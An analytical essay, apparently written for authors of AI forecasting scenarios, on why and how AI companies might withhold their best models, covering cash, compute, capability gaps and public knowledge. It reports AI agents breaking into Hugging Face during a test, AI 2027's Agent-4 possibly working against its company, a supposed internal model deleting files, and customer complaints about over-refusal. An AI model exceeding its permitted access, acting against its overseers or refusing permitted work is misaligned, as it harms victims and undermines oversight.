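The same method gives a rough answer for the real companies. OpenAI has told investors that its revenue could reach about $105 billion in 2027, and The Information expects it to use up another $40 billion of cash that year, according to NTV. If revenue stayed at $50 billion instead and spending went ahead as planned, OpenAI would use up about $95 billion of cash over the year. If it starts 2027 with around $120 billion, its money would last about 15 months. It could raise more money or cut its plans, but some of the assets on its balance sheet may also be hard to spend.

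Anthropic could afford to withhold a model for much longer. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything. At its July to September pace, Anthropic's revenue would be about $67 billion a year, which is $36 billion less than the deals would cost. Its cash and the proceeds of its listing come to about $212 billion, enough to cover that shortfall for nearly six years, or about three if revenue halved. Staff and other costs would shorten both periods, but Anthropic still looks able to afford withholding a model for a year.

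Under these estimates, a scenario set in early 2027 can have a company like Anthropic withhold its best model for a year without any new source of money. If the company is more like OpenAI, the scenario should include a funding round, a spending cut or a product that keeps sales growing.

### Investors who can't see the model

When a company's sales don't cover its costs, investors have to make up the difference while it withholds a model. Some will pay for research they can't see. Safe Superintelligence, for example, has attracted investors without having a product to sell, though it needs far less money than OpenBrain would.

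Anthropic's listing is a larger but less direct test. Mowshowitz describes the core business plan in its filing as "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Investors read that plan and bought $81 billion of shares. But they could also see that sales had risen fourteenfold in a year, so their decision doesn't show that they would have paid for the research alone.

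OpenAI has had more trouble raising money. In September it wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Investors showed less interest than it had expected, so it lowered its targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion. Its unreleased models were producing striking results in mathematics at the time, but investors still worried about its finances. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts its operating loss for the latest quarter at $13.5 billion. Markets were also nervous about AI in general, so sluggish sales were probably only part of the reason investors were less interested than expected.

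A company could try to reassure investors by showing them the withheld model in private, as FrontierAI does in CFG's *Take-off*. This works best for an unlisted company, which can choose a few large investors and have them sign confidentiality agreements. A demonstration can prove that the model is good at research, but not that anyone will pay for what it discovers. American rules generally forbid a listed company to give important information to selected investors while keeping it from the rest, unless those investors agree to keep it secret. Investors who agree usually can't trade the shares until the information is public, so private demonstrations do little to support the share price.

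Selling the model to a few customers at a high price would bring in substantial revenue, but it could more plausibly make up for a fall in the company's income than replace all of it. Dean suggests in a note that companies and institutions might pay a lot for early access to sensitive abilities such as cyber defence. About 250 organisations spend at least $10 million a year with Anthropic, according to Associated Press figures quoted by Hindustan Times. If the company in the example had 250 such customers, each would have to pay $240 million a year to replace its entire income of $5 billion a month. After a year in which revenue fell by 3% a month, the company would be earning about $1.5 billion a month less than at the start, and each of the 250 would have to pay $73 million a year to make up the difference.

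### What a listing changes

A stock market listing gives a company a large sum at once and then puts it under regular scrutiny. In the United States, a listed company must publish accounts every quarter, have its annual accounts audited and describe the main risks to its business. It must also discuss known trends that are likely to affect its revenue significantly. No general rule requires it to disclose its unreleased models. But if it knew that withholding one was likely to cut its sales sharply, it would have to warn investors of the fall and could not mislead them about the cause.

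Anthropic's IPO filing gives an idea of how much a company tells investors. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the company disclosed it had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. Anthropic also warned that using AI to speed up its own research might make its models advance faster than its safety work. Investors therefore learned about the research and some of the dangers, but not exactly what the company's best internal model could do.

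A company can also keep its finances hidden for months after it files to go public. Anthropic sent regulators a confidential draft on June 1 and published the filing almost five months later. OpenAI also filed confidentially in June and has not yet set a date. A scenario's company can keep its finances hidden if it stays private or is still at this early stage, but it will probably have to publish its accounts before it has as much new money as Anthropic.

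A planned listing also gives managers a reason to release models. In December, Brockman told OpenAI's staff that the company would face closer scrutiny of its business results once it was public. He wanted most projects to pay off within about six months, NTV reports. Anthropic made its public models more useful in September, shortly before its own listing. Axios reports that customers had complained about refusals and that the new versions would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often. If a company in a scenario lists its shares and withholds its best model within the same few months, the scenario should explain why the managers accept the risk to the share price.

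Shareholders who object to withholding a model for a long time might be unable to stop it. Mowshowitz notes that a special class of shares lets Anthropic's founders largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay. Investors in such a company can push the share price down by selling, but they can't force the founders to release a model. They have the most influence when the company needs to sell more shares.

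### How OpenBrain divides its chips

Even a company with unlimited cash would still have to divide its chips between customer compute, which serves users, and research compute, which runs experiments, training and internal AI workers. Dean forecasts this split for the leading company and gives the total in H100 equivalents, where one unit is the processing power of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. He calls this part of his forecast a best guess.

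| Use | 2026 | April–June 2027 | October–December 2027, if OpenBrain keeps racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 27% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 23% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 6% | 21% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 28% | 19% | 13% |
| Monitoring the models | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Average total, in H100 equivalents | 4 million | 9 million | 15 million |

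The customers' share of compute falls by about a third between 2026 and the spring of 2027, but total compute more than doubles. OpenBrain therefore serves its customers with the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in the spring, up from 1.1 million the year before. Compute for experiments grows much faster, from the equivalent of about 240,000 H100s to 1.9 million. Because new chips keep arriving, OpenBrain can give research a larger share without taking any from its customers. If an author delays the new data centres, the company faces a much harsher choice between research and customers.

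The share going to training runs falls more than the share going to customers over the same period, by 13 percentage points compared with 9. In the scenario, OpenBrain decides in June 2027 not to start new giant training runs and keeps improving the model it has.

In the same month, according to *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25% for experiments. The 25% is higher than Dean's 21%, but his figure is an average over three months in which the share is rising. The AI workers get a small share because they are useful only if they can test their ideas. Dean keeps them at 6% for the rest of the year because running more of them would produce more ideas but leave fewer chips for experiments.

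His explanation for the customers' falling share is the closest the project comes to a calculation behind OpenBrain's decision to withhold. He expects the leading company to delay releasing its frontier models in 2027 because they make its research so much more productive. But the forecast assumes this choice, so an author can't use the falling share as independent evidence that companies will withhold.

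### How real companies divide theirs

Dean's total is close to the trend so far. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind about 1.6 million and Anthropic about 1.2 million. The ranges are wide, with DeepMind's running from 1 million to 2.5 million. If OpenAI's total grows about fourfold in 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years, it will average a little under Dean's 4 million for the year.

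The companies divide their compute differently. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Dean had forecast that customers would get 30% in 2025, so research got a smaller share at OpenAI than he assumed. OpenAI could therefore gain more research compute by moving chips away from customers, but it would also lose more sales.

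Anthropic is much closer to OpenBrain. According to Tom's Hardware, it spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion (27%) went to serving paying customers. Free users accounted for at most another 7%. At least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. These are shares of cost, which may differ a little from shares of chips.

A year earlier, serving paying customers had accounted for as much as 44% of Anthropic's compute spending. That share fell because research spending grew about fivefold while spending on customers a little more than doubled. As in Dean's forecast, customers got a smaller share of a much larger total. Anthropic released several new models in that time, so a falling customer share is not by itself a sign that a company is withholding models.

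Moving chips away from customers would still have been expensive. Anthropic told investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded its compute, so most of its chips could have earned money. It took in nearly $7 for every dollar it spent serving paying customers. At that average rate, moving a tenth of its compute from customers to research would have cost it about $6 billion in sales over six months. The real loss would be smaller, because a company would turn away its least profitable customers first or raise its prices.

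### What research gains from more chips

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, with 40 serving customers and 60 doing research. It withholds its new model and moves 10 units from serving customers to research. It can then serve 25% fewer requests, and research has about 17% more compute.

Research may speed up by less than 17%, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and a company runs its most promising ones first. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that research speed is proportional to research compute raised to some exponent. With an exponent of 0.5, research would go 8% faster, since (70/60)^0.5 = 1.08.

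| Exponent | Gain from moving 10 units | Gain from moving all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 12% | 47% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% |

The right exponent is uncertain and probably changes over time. When a company has few researchers and plenty of chips, extra chips add little. They become more valuable once AI supplies plenty of research labour, as it does for OpenBrain in 2027. An author could reasonably use a low exponent for 2026 and a higher one for late 2027. Chips would then become a stronger reason for withholding as the story goes on.

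The result also depends on which chips count as research compute. In Dean's figures for 2026, experiments use 6 units out of 100. If compute for experiments is the only thing holding research back, adding 10 units would speed up research by 63%, even with an exponent of 0.5. But the company could also take those 10 units from its training runs, which use 40. To justify taking them from customers, the scenario's author has to explain why training can't spare them.

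An 8% gain would matter less to OpenBrain than keeping Agent-2 away from rivals. From January to June 2027, OpenBrain makes about 121 weeks' worth of unaided progress, so an 8% gain would add about 10 weeks. Withholding Agent-2 from equally skilled rivals adds about 26 weeks to its lead over the same period. The extra chips alone are therefore a fairly weak reason to withhold, unless the exponent is close to 1 or OpenBrain takes far more than a quarter of its customer compute.

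Moving chips from serving customers to research also makes cash run out sooner. If the company in the first example served 25% fewer requests and lost 25% of its revenue, it would earn $3.75 billion a month and its $60 billion would last 14 months instead of 20. It would give up six months of funding to make its research 8% faster. A company that expects to finish something decisive within a year might accept this, but one that needs three years probably wouldn't.

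### Selling a smaller model

A distilled model can ease both limits. OpenBrain's small models cost a tenth as much to run as the large models they are distilled from. Suppose the company with 100 units replaces its public model with one that needs a tenth as much compute per request. It could serve the same requests with 4 units instead of 40 and move the other 36 to research. With an exponent of 0.5, research would go 26% faster.

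Lower prices usually attract more use, so the company would probably not save all 36 units. If it cut its price to a fifth and customers made five times as many requests, its revenue would stay the same and it would need 20 units to serve them. The other 20 could go to research, which would go about 15% faster. If requests rose tenfold at that reduced price, revenue would double, but serving customers would take all 40 units and research would gain nothing.

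Recent savings have been smaller than OpenBrain's. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 cut the cost of typical work by about 25% compared with Fable 5. These are costs to customers, and Anthropic attributed the savings to both lower prices and better efficiency. The newer models were also better, so a company doesn't always have to sell a weaker model to save chips.

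Distillation also has drawbacks. Generating the training answers temporarily takes chips away from research, and the company has to test the small model and add safeguards. Once the model is on sale, rivals can copy some of its abilities or use it for their own research, which may shorten the company's lead.

A shortage of chips may not justify withholding a model for long. Dean expects better algorithms to shrink the most capable model to a fifth of its size by the end of 2027. Serving the full model would then cost much less, and OpenBrain would also have more chips. An author whose company withholds a model in January because it is expensive to run should check whether that reason still holds in December.

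A company can withhold its best model and keep selling others, but people who judge these scenarios often assume that it stops selling altogether. In the cash example, this mistake cuts the estimated time before the money runs out from 15 months to 7.5. In the compute example, it assigns all 40 customer units to research, when the company may have moved only 10. The mistake can therefore make withholding look ruinous, and also far more useful than it is. OpenBrain never stops selling, and in Dean's forecast it uses more chips to serve customers at the end of 2027 than at the beginning.

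## Setting the gap between internal and public models

A company that withholds its best model keeps selling an older or smaller one, so a scenario author has to specify how far apart the two are. The author can express this gap in months, in points on a capability index, or as a list of tasks that only the internal model can do. Working out all three is useful because a gap that looks modest in months can be very large in capability.

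### Three ways to measure it

The gap is the number of months from the day staff start using a model for real work to the day the company puts that model, or one about as good, on general release. Comparable models count because some models never reach general release, such as Mythos Preview, whose public equivalent was Fable 5.

Companies seldom give the date of first internal use, so outsiders often have to measure the gap from a model's announcement. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with a publication date of December 20, 2024 and a release date of April 16, 2025. The gap was therefore nearly four months, plus however long staff had been using the model before December. This figure also doesn't measure how much better the internal model was.

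The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score, can be used to convert a gap in months into a gap in capability. The first version of GPT-4 scores 126, GPT-5 scores 150, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 158. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, or 1.25 points a month, so a four-month gap should be worth about 5 points. This fits the o3 case well, since o3 scores 147, which is 5 or 6 points more than the reasoning models OpenAI was selling while o3 was unreleased, such as o3-mini.

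But outsiders could calculate that gap only after the release. Epoch AI's table also includes Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, an unreleased system from May 2026, but gives it no score. The scores are also imprecise, and Epoch AI's range for GPT-5.5 is 155 to 166. Part of that uncertainty probably affects all recent models alike, so the difference between two models may be clearer than either score, but a gap of 2 points means very little. A single score can also hide uneven progress, because a model that is far better at mathematics and no better at anything else may gain only a few points.

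Tasks are the easiest measure for readers to picture. An author might write that the internal model can finish a two-week research project alone, while the public one needs a person to step in every day. For a fair comparison, both models should have the same tools and budget, and the author should note separately any task that the public model could do if its safeguards didn't block it. Listing only the internal model's greatest successes would exaggerate the gap.

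Whichever measure an author uses, they should state the gap for a particular date, because it changes with each release. Suppose a company's staff get a better model every three months, and customers get each one four months after the staff do. When staff start using the April model, customers still have the October model, which went on sale in February. In May customers get the January model. At 15 points a year, each new model adds 3.75 points, so the gap is 7.5 points in April and 3.75 points in May and June. In July the next internal model widens it to 7.5 points again. The average gap is 5 points, which equals four months of progress, but a scene set just before a public launch should show a wider gap than one set just after.

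### Turning statements into numbers

Developers and their staff usually describe the gap in words, as when Anthropic rated Model 2 "somewhat more capable" than Mythos 5. One way to turn such a description into a number is to compare it with ordinary upgrades. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Opus 4.6 scores about 5 points more than Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.7 scores only 1 point more than Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each added about 2 points. "Somewhat more capable" could therefore mean 1 to 5 points, or one to four months of normal progress.

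The employees who spoke to Mills in November used a stronger phrase, "far more powerful". Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, a summary of her article, links their concerns to rapid gains in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research. Most scenarios need the gains in AI research. Still, staff may be comparing their newest model at its best with a public model in everyday use, which would make the gap look as wide as possible. A scenario author who takes "far more powerful" to mean 10 points is assuming eight months of normal progress beyond the flagship models both companies launched that same month. That is possible, but it needs an explanation, such as faster research or a new training method.

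The known waits are shorter. Customers waited about three and a half months for the equivalent of Mythos Preview, at least four for o3 and six for GPT-4. For a scenario set around the end of 2026, a gap of three to six months, or about 4 to 8 points, is easy to defend.

### Mathematical results from unreleased models

Mathematics provides the clearest public evidence that companies have more capable models than the ones they sell, because outsiders can check a proof without using the model that produced it. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. OpenAI said former medallists had graded the answers, so the score did not come from the competition's own markers. According to AI Frontiers, the model was still months from release when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August, so customers got a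 better model but a gap in mathematics remained.

A year later an unreleased research version of Claude made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is about where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros lie where the hypothesis requires, and Anthropic reported that Claude had raised this minimum to 67.2%. Two Anthropic mathematicians checked the argument, and Claude also wrote a version that a computer could verify.

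Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that in September OpenAI used an unreleased model to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid flow. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), many people find the result credible, but it has not yet been formally recognized.

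People also disagree about how OpenAI reached the result. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the same problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. He alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this and said that the internal model had solved a related problem independently, by very different means. If the method came from outside OpenAI, the result is weaker evidence of what the model could do alone.

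On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from its unreleased model. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 significant results. Many have computer-checked proofs, but The Next Web reported that OpenAI had warned that the others could contain errors. An author should not treat the number of manuscripts as the number of correct results.

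Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on November 20. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. He had developed it with an internal version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Models seen as too powerful to release*, another summary of Mills's article, also describes the model as unreleased.

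*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement issued the next day by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certifies the proof and explains the checks. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, not an easier one that looked similar. Several checking programs, some written independently in different languages, then accepted the proof.

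Mathematicians will need longer to understand the proof. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, accepts the result of the computer check but doesn't yet understand why the proof works, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize, and ETV Bharat reports that the institute's rules require publication and at least two years of scrutiny.

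The computer checks are very strong evidence that the proof is correct, but they can't show which model found it, how much it cost or how much a person contributed. By his own account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge played an important part. He chose two ideas to combine and guided the work to a promising setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline runs almost six weeks, from an OpenAI result on October 6 to November 16. The proof is therefore evidence of what an unreleased model can do with an expert's direction and another company's published result. It is weaker evidence of how the same model would compare with the public Claude if both worked alone.

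### Better models and bigger budgets

A company can also get a remarkable result by spending far more on a problem than a customer would. ETV Bharat reported that OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents and spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes.

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the company can recognise a correct answer. Over n independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^n. A customer who pays for 10 attempts has a 1% chance. A company that makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance, and with 10,000 attempts it is almost certain to succeed. The company could therefore reliably solve a problem that its customers almost never solve, even though both use the same model.

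Mathematics suits this approach because a program such as Lean can identify the one correct proof among thousands of bad ones. Where nobody can easily check the answers, extra attempts mostly produce more answers to choose from. Real attempts are also less independent than the calculation assumes. If the model lacks a necessary idea, it may fail 10,000 times in the same way, so making many attempts can't replace a better model on every problem.

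Publicly available models can produce striking results. In July 2026, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release, to find a counterexample to the decades-old Jacobian conjecture. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that experts considered this a milestone. An outsider who saw only the result might have guessed that Anthropic was hiding a much stronger model.

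The fairest way to compare the two models is to give the public model the same problem, tools, human help and budget that the internal model had. If it still fails, the internal model is probably better, at least at mathematics. Understanding AI points out that this kind of skill may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model could solve famous problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. An author can safely use the 2026 results to justify a wide gap in mathematics, but needs other evidence for a comparable gap in persuasion, management or choosing research projects.

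### How faster research widens the gap

A four-month gap is worth 5 points if AI keeps improving at the pace of 2024 to 2026. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a progress multiplier of 10 in June 2027, which makes its overall pace about five times normal (half of 1 plus half of 10 is 5.5). At five times the normal pace, a four-month gap is worth 25 points.

| Period | Progress multiplier | Overall pace | Points in four months at that pace |
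|---|---|---|---|
| Trend since 2024 | Not separated out | 1 | 5 |
| January 2027 in *AI 2027* | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| March 2027 in *AI 2027* | 4 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| June 2027 in *AI 2027* | 10 | 5.5 | 27.5 |
| August 2027 in *AI 2027* | 25 | 13 | 65 |

The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 24 points and took almost two and a half years. A company whose internal model is 25 points ahead of its public one is therefore withholding about as much progress as the public saw between those two models. Its release delay is still four months, which used to put the public one good upgrade behind, so its executives may believe that their release policy hasn't changed.

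The table applies each pace to the full four months, which would exaggerate a gap in *AI 2027* because OpenBrain speeds up so quickly. A model that is four months old at the end of June dates from the end of February. Since then, OpenBrain has spent three months at 2.5 times the normal pace and one at 5.5 times, which adds up to 13 months of normal progress, or about 16 points. Adding up the months this way avoids the exaggeration whenever the multiplier is rising.

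The 15 points a year already include whatever help AI was giving researchers, so multiplying them by the full pace counts some of that help twice. If the multiplier during that period was 1.5, progress without AI would have been about 12 points a year, and four months at OpenBrain's June pace would be worth 22 points instead of 27.5. The highest values in the table are the least meaningful, because GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 are only 32 points apart and nobody knows how the index would behave 65 points beyond a public model.

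The same method gives a rough figure for OpenBrain itself. OpenBrain makes about 17 months of normal progress from the start of January to the end of June 2027. If its public Agent-1 stays at the level the company had reached in January, the gap will have grown by about 21 points shortly before the July launch.

If safety testing takes a fixed amount of time, the gap also widens as research speeds up, even when a company releases every model as soon as it passes. To keep the gap at 5 points while progress runs five times faster, the company would have to cut its four-month delay to about 24 days. Anthropic took six weeks just to get Mythos Preview from its first internal users to its first partners. At five times the normal pace, a six-week delay would create a gap of about 9 points.

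### How the lead limits the gap

But competition limits the gap. To keep its customers, a leading developer needs a public model at least as good as its rivals'. How long it can withhold a better model therefore depends on how far behind its rivals are and how long they wait to release their own.

Competition limits the gap between the leader's internal and public models to roughly its lead over the nearest rival plus that rival's release delay. Suppose the rival reaches each level of ability six months after the leader and takes another three months to release a model. The rival's public model is then about as good as the leader's internal model was nine months earlier, so to match it, the leader has to release a model no more than nine months behind its best internal one. If the rival releases immediately, the limit falls to six months.

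A leader that reaches this limit doesn't have to close the gap. It can release a model slightly better than the rival's and keep the rest of its advantage, as OpenBrain does with Agent-3-mini. It can also exceed the limit for a while if it has enough cash to withstand losing customers. A scenario's author can therefore use the lead to check the gap they chose, but a company may have good reasons to keep its gap well below the lead. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5 long before it expected rivals to match Mythos Preview.

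The limit becomes much looser if rivals withhold too. If two companies are a month apart and both keep each new model in-house for a year, the leader can be 13 months ahead of its own customers before the other company puts it under pressure, and the follower can be 11 months ahead of its own. This could happen under a government project, or if both companies were afraid of their models. It could also happen without an agreement if each company was waiting for the other to launch first. The mathematical results of 2026 look a little like this. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in September, and Alpöge announced the Riemann proof in November. Both companies had impressive unreleased models, and it was far from clear which was ahead.

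Other developers, including those that publish their models' weights, may then set the limit. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. This lag is between different companies' public models, so it is closer to one company's lead over another than to an internal-public gap. It does not measure how long a closed company keeps its models in-house.

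The gap between open-weight models and the best closed model on sale can be added to the gap between that closed model and the best one inside its developer. If each gap is four months, anyone relying on open weights is about eight months behind the frontier. *AI 2027* makes a similar correction in a note. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1. The note puts the true gap at more than a month, because OpenAI had probably had a model of R1's ability for some time before it released o1. A full comparison would also subtract the time that DeepSeek kept R1 to itself.

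Open-weight models also limit how long the closed companies could all withhold their best models. If these companies stopped improving their public models, open-weight ones would catch up in about four months at the recent pace, and customers would have little reason to keep paying. But some open-weight developers train on the answers of closed models, so they might slow down if only old models were available to learn from. The four-month lag also comes from a period without an extreme research speed-up, and a leader working at five times the normal pace would pull further ahead of them every month.

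Epoch AI's figures also show that months convert only roughly into points. Four months should be worth 5 points, but the average difference between open and closed models was 8. This may be partly because scores rise in jumps. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level that Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. Kimi K2.6 was then five months behind, which should be worth about 6 points, but its score was nearly 8 points lower. An author who gives the gap in both months and points should allow for a discrepancy of a few points.

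### Signs of a badly set gap

Most mistakes show up when a reader puts the gap beside the rest of the plot:

- The gap widens although the lead, the company's motive and the speed of research all stay the same. Something else must have changed, such as the supply of chips or the time needed for testing, and the author should say what it was.
- The delay stays at four months while research becomes five times faster, but outsiders are no more surprised by each launch than they were before.
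- The company withholds its model for longer than the lead and its rivals' release delays allow, yet its customers stay and its revenue keeps growing.
- A major release has no effect on the gap, even for a few weeks.
- The internal model is equally far ahead at everything, although the evidence for it comes only from mathematics or coding.
- The leader has a secret model while every rival's best model is on sale. The author has probably used public models to set the lead and forgotten that rivals can withhold as well.
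- The company releases a model within days of finishing it, with no account of how it tested the model so quickly.

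## Working out what the public can know

A company that keeps its best model in-house has some control over what outsiders learn about it. They may know that the model exists, what it can do, what the company uses it for, or how fast the company's models are improving. In 2026, outsiders usually knew one or two of these things about a withheld model and had to guess the rest. Scenarios often treat these four things as a single secret, which the public knows nothing about until a leak and fully understands afterwards.

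### What withholding hides

The public can know that a model exists even if the company withholds it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on the same day that it restricted access. To keep a model's existence secret, the company and everyone who works with the model also have to stay silent.

Withholding a model makes it much harder for the public to learn what it can do. Thousands of people try a model that is on sale on their own problems and publish the results. If the model is withheld, outsiders have only the developer's test scores and whatever work the developer chooses to show them, such as a mathematical proof. They can check the proof, but they can't test the model themselves to find out where it fails.

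The public learns very little from a release about how a company uses its model internally. Customers can't see how many copies the staff run, or on which experiments. An author whose scenario includes a release therefore shouldn't assume that the public knows how much of the company's research the model does.

To judge how fast models are improving, outsiders need dated results from several models. If a company withholds one model, outsiders get one result late. If it withholds several in a row, its progress may appear to have stopped, and outsiders can't tell whether it has stalled or sped up.

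### Who knows about OpenBrain's models

In *AI 2027*, about 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 American officials know Agent-2's full abilities in January 2027, as do the Chinese spies inside the company. The public may well know that the model exists, since OpenBrain gives a reason for not releasing it. But the public doesn't know how good it is, or that it has tripled the pace of OpenBrain's research.

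Word spreads slowly through the government during the spring. In May, OpenBrain's contract with the Department of Defense starts to require security clearances, and some employees who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs or their access because they might become whistleblowers. In July, the release of Agent-3-mini shows the public roughly what OpenBrain could do in the spring, but not what it is about to do with Agent-4.

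The public first hears of Agent-4 in October, when a whistleblower gives the New York Times an internal memo warning that the model may be working against the company. The newspaper also describes tests of the model's abilities in persuasion, biological weapons and white-collar work. Congress issues subpoenas, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Allied governments realise that Washington has been showing them obsolete models.

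The public learns about Agent-4 from the leak, only about a month after the model enters the story. By then OpenBrain is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so that delay amounts to roughly four years' worth of progress.

Even without secrecy, the public in *AI 2027* might underestimate AI, because superintelligence sounds like science fiction. People also underestimated models that were already on sale. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) argued that the year's greatest advances were in coding agents, which most people, including journalists and policymakers, never use. Ordinary ChatGPT users hardly noticed the improvements, because older models already answered their questions well enough. A scenario can therefore have a badly informed public without any secrecy, and its author should explain why people believe a leak.

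### How the news got out in 2026

The public first learned of Mythos Preview by accident. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported on March 26 that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store. The company's blog software made uploaded files public by default, and the store held nearly 3,000 unpublished files. Two security researchers had found the material separately. Anthropic closed the store after Nolan's magazine, Fortune, alerted the company.

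According to the draft, Anthropic had finished training the model, which scored "dramatically higher" than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. The draft also described the model as expensive to run and included Anthropic's plan to give it first to people who defend software. Anthropic confirmed that the model existed and that a few customers were already trying it. Thirty days after staff began using Mythos Preview, the public knew that it existed and roughly what Anthropic thought of it, but not how much work it was doing inside the company.

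The accident brought the news forward by only 12 days, since Anthropic published the system card on April 7. The draft existed because Anthropic was preparing an announcement, and a company with no plans to announce its model would have no such draft to expose. An author who wants OpenBrain to reveal Agent-2 by accident therefore needs a different document, such as a slide from an internal meeting.

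The public learned of Model 2 in August through a risk report, which Axios covered. Its training had ended in July, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The same article describes two newer unreleased models. Model 3 finished training in August or September and Model 4 in September or October, and the public learned of both on November 5. The article also mentions an unreleased Anthropic model from 2022. This may be the model an employee had already compared to ChatGPT. If it isn't, the public didn't hear of it for about four years.

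The information about Models 3 and 4 came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had given METR about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. METR's main finding was that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also concluded that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026.

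This finding lets an author defend a higher progress multiplier. If algorithms account for half of AI progress and AI caused at least half of the extra pace, the multiplier is between 1.9 and 2.8. The companies' earlier figures implied a multiplier between 1.3 and 2. The new range is rough because benchmark scores are only one measure of progress and AI was already helping researchers before October 2025. Staff using the best internal model estimated that it multiplied their own productivity by about 12, so an author who heard only from staff might greatly overestimate how fast the company's models were improving.

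OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November 18 update to its September post, gave outsiders more information about the use of internal models. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at customer prices. With these figures, a scenario writer can describe a working day at OpenAI in some detail, although OpenAI chose what to measure.

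An accident or attack can also reveal a model that its developer would rather not discuss. In July 2026, OpenAI agents, including an unreleased model, broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company worked out on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. The public waited about six weeks after the disclosure for a full explanation, which came when OpenAI published that report on August 26. METR's *Featured Research* gives the same date for an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour.

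In this case the victim was another company, which had its own reasons to speak publicly. If an internal model deleted its developer's files, people outside the company might never hear about it. An author who wants an incident to expose a secret model should therefore make the victim someone who doesn't work for the developer.

The remaining channels are narrower. Mathematical results from unreleased models clearly show one ability, and the anonymous staff who spoke to Axios in November showed that people inside the companies were worried. Neither told outsiders much about the models' everyday use.

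### OpenAI's pretraining figures

In November OpenAI also published a measure of progress that AI companies normally keep private. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave figures for how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The text was code from OpenAI's own systems that the models had not trained on.

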